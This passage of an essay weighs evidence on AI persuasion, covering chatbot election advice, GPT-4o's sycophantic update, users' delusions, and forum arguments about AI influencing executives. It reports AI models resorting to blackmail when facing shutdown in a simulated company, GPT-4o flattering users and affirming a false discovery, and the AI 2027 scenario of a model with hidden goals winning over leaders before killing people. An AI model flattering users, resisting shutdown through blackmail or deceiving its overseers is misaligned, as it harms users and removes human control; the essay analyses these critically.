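The human figure is a rough baseline, because people on the forum don't write each comment as part of a contest. The experiment also caused an outcry over consent when the forum's moderators revealed it, and the researchers never formally published their results. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later studied the accounts' tactics. The setting matters for the argument about attention, because everyone who posts on r/changemyview has asked strangers to persuade them.

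Many people now also ask chatbots for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who was torn over the mayoral primary and asked Claude what to do. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, and no campaign had to pay for her attention.

Researchers at Princeton tested how often ChatGPT gives such advice by sending election questions through real users' accounts. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that before the midterms, ChatGPT named a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to users who said which issue they cared about most. A week after the election, it told them whom they should have voted for in 34 of 616 answers. The number was low before the vote largely because OpenAI had integrated an official voting-information service into ChatGPT. Before the vote, 78 per cent of answers to such questions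 cited that service, and afterwards none did. This kind of caution therefore depends on the company's decision to keep it in place.

Users might trust a chatbot less if they suspected its owner of taking sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded participants 28 per cent less when a short message first told them that it was biased against their party. Most of the effect remained despite the warning, and politicians can use such warnings to discredit accurate answers as easily as slanted ones.

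### Flattery that nobody intended

The Princeton researchers also found that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when it could draw on its memory of that user, though after the election the lean was small enough to be due to chance. Commercial training tends to push chatbots towards agreeing with users, but Kalla's chatbot argued against what people believed. We therefore can't learn much from his result about a chatbot that agrees with its users too readily.

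On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days users were sharing examples of the model extravagantly praising ridiculous business plans and congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but people who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI released it.

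Barnes had warned of this failure. She and OpenAI's critics were lucky that the case was so obvious. A milder version might have stayed in the product for months, because the ratings that caused the problem would also have made customers look happy.

In deliberate persuasion, the persuader chooses the conclusion, whereas a flattering chatbot takes the user's own belief and returns it with better arguments. The chatbot's operator may have no opinion on the subject. Bans on influence operations don't address flattery, and testing how well a model argues for an assigned position wouldn't either.

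Even brief flattery from a chatbot can affect how people behave towards others. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon (2025) ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. Companies that measure quality by asking customers may therefore favour flattering models.

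Evidence about longer use is thinner. In a four-week trial in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants decided how much time to spend, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The assigned formats and topics had smaller and less consistent effects. The trial had no group without a chatbot and didn't measure whether anyone's opinions had moved towards those in the chatbot's answers.

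Some users nevertheless became attached enough to GPT-4o to protest when OpenAI replaced it with a new model in August 2025. So many protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Barnes had imagined companies using companions to stir up such protests, but these users protested without any company asking them to.

### Delusions

The most disturbing reports are about people who lose touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. He asked ChatGPT a question about pi, then spent about 300 hours over the next three weeks discussing what it called a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT kept answering that it was. He sent warnings to government agencies. He stopped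 believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

Brooks questioned the source repeatedly and finally consulted another, as Mercier would expect of a vigilant person. He still lost three weeks, partly because the source itself answered his doubts.

Nobody knows how many such cases chatbots cause. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, so a service that large would have many users with such symptoms even if it caused none of them. To find out whether chatbots add to the total, researchers would need to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, or compare rates of illness before and after chatbots became common.

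In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in roughly one in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of risk more favourably than others. The researchers couldn't see what happened to users afterwards, so the figure describes what Claude wrote more than its effects on them.

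These cases are evidence that ordinary text can have extreme effects on some people, which don't show up in the averages from political experiments. They are weak evidence of persuasive skill, because GPT-4o didn't select Brooks, had no plan for him, and gained nothing when he wrote to the authorities. To get a particular person to do a particular thing, a system would have to control a process that nobody was controlling in the known cases.

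### Simon's bottleneck

In 2023, Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon remains sceptical but accepts that AI can persuade. He writes that five years ago he would have doubted that a chatbot could beat experienced campaigners at raising money. But he calls persuasiveness the easy part. A persuader first has to get someone's attention, then shift a view the person may already hold firmly.

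He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs about $100 by traditional methods and $48 to $75 with a language model. With $100,000, a campaign could win over about 1,000 voters by traditional methods or between 1,300 and 2,100 with AI. The saving is useful but limited, even though the software can hold millions of conversations for almost nothing, because most of the money still goes on reaching people. To match these costs at Tadepalli's rates, a campaign could spend no more than about 1 to 2.5 cents per AI text.

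Tadepalli makes a similar argument and adds that volunteers for an experiment probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and that they trust the AI by default. The experiment with warnings about bias partly supports the claim about trust.

Simon's argument fits the evidence on texting and foreign propaganda, as well as Kalla's two very different results. Like Simon's 2023 paper, it explains less about the owner of a popular chatbot, who already has an audience. The owner's influence depends on whether users raise the relevant subjects, whether they would notice a slant, and what the company has chosen to do.

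### Persuading a few powerful people

Several writers on LessWrong think evidence about voters is beside the point. *Slightly super persuasion will do* opens with a friend's objection that people compete for power as they do for profit, so easy opportunities don't last. The friend adds that society adapts to new tricks, whereas a computer's operating system can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The post replies that an AI would need to influence only a few well-placed people. It names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have made, and because anyone who controlled such a company could reach hundreds of millions of users and place hidden flaws in software everywhere.

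At least one person in that position, Elon Musk, seems to take the idea seriously. In October 2026 he wrote that super-persuasive superintelligences were going to overpower many people's judgement, possibly including his own.

This reply avoids the attention bottleneck, since executives of AI companies talk to their own models, but it changes the claim. Tadepalli and Simon deny that AI persuasion is reshaping elections, and an AI's influence on chief executives would not prove them wrong. Nor can the midterms show whether an AI could win over a handful of leaders.

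The post's main evidence is the people who have developed delusions, whose cases it treats as proof that existing AI can already "hack" human beings. These cases are better evidence that an AI could find vulnerable people in a large crowd than that it could manipulate a chosen group of powerful people. If one user in 10,000 is that vulnerable, a service with 800 million users has 80,000 such people, but the chance that a given group of 20 executives includes at least one is only 0.2 per cent. The chance would be higher if these executives were unusually susceptible, but the post's only evidence for that would be an impression of their personalities.

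A commenter on the post suggested a more modest route, in which a likeable AI, something like GPT-4o, attracts several talented people who grow attached to it and begin working together on its behalf. The AI would mainly bring them together rather than direct them. The commenter admitted that the security experts and engineers such a plan requires seem unusually resistant to falling for chatbots. The protests over GPT-4o show that users will act together for a model's sake, but the protesters wanted to keep a product, and OpenAI could have refused.

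Another reader asked what an AI would do with political influence if it couldn't yet run a civilisation without people. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved and speed up the deployment of robots. In that case, persuasion would give other abilities time to mature.

### AI 2027

Persuasion plays much the same role in *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario about advanced AI. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. In the scenario, models built by a fictional company, OpenBrain, take over AI research. One of them secretly has goals of its own and designs its successor, Agent-5, to share those goals.

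In the ending where the company presses ahead, Agent-5 is better at politics than any human. It wins over OpenBrain's leaders and then the government, mainly by giving excellent advice, being pleasant to work with and dwelling on the danger of losing to China. Officials gradually give it more responsibility, including building factories and robots, until it no longer needs people and kills them.

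Voters and propaganda matter very little in this scenario, a considerable change from the contest of ideologies that Kokotajlo described in 2020. Agent-5 never has to compete for attention, because its audience asks for its opinion every day. The order of events also differs from Altman's forecast, since the AI becomes a superhuman politician only after it has surpassed people at AI research.

By that stage it isn't clear how much persuasion matters. The leaders of a company whose research they no longer understand would have strong reasons to follow their best model's advice even if it weren't persuasive, and a rival racing to overtake them would give them another. A reader who doubts that anyone can be talked into anything could still find the story plausible. To test it, researchers would have to study how often managers overrule an AI adviser that has usually been right, and whether they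 can tell when its advice starts to serve some other purpose. Survey experiments on housing or immigration policy don't measure either of these.

### Bribery and blackmail

Others defend the idea of superhuman persuasion by defining persuasion more broadly. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that the most effective method is to bribe or blackmail someone and make the offer or threat believable. On this view, an AI that can discover everyone's secrets, fears and desires will obviously be more persuasive than any human.

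With that definition, the claim is much easier to believe but has little to do with the original one. Yudkowsky's protocol for the AI-box game forbade real bribes and threats because he wanted to show what words alone could do. The experiments with debaters don't support the wider claim either, since they tested information and argument. An AI that pays people needs money, and one that blackmails them needs access to private information and a way to carry out its threat. Banks, police and computer security can't do much about a good argument, but they can make each of these harder to get.

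The danger is real. In June 2025 Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company where they could read the emails of an executive who was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and models from other developers did so at similar or somewhat lower rates. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and no real person had to decide whether to give in. The result shows what models will try when they have leverage, and it would be just as worrying if they all wrote badly.

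### Misinformation scholars take up the subject

While these arguments continued on the forums, AI persuasion became a busy academic field, and some of its researchers were misinformation scholars who had little connection with the forums. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot, since nicknamed DebunkBot, reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent. The effect was still there two months later and lasted far better than the shifts in the political experiments. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) returns to the question of how it works.

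The three also worked with Adam Gleave, Kellin Pelrine and Matthew Kowal of FAR.AI, the safety organisation that had tested whether models would argue for terrorism. Together with two other researchers, they reported in January 2026 that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as lower it among people who had been unsure. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people. Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism, also paid for research by Chen, Kalla and colleagues on what AI persuasion costs. Sceptics now cite that work.

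In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that most experiments in the field treat persuasion as a short-term change in a survey answer and ignore what people think the machine is. They read the DebunkBot transcripts and found that the participants most committed to a conspiracy theory often resisted. Some thought the chatbot was naive, and one complained that it took "anything that is written out or told to you as the truth".

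Wardle and colleagues want researchers to ask people beforehand whose interests they think a chatbot serves, and to check whether a failed attempt at persuasion leaves a resistant person more convinced of their original view. Most experiments so far report an average, in which one person's hardened view offsets part of another's change of mind.
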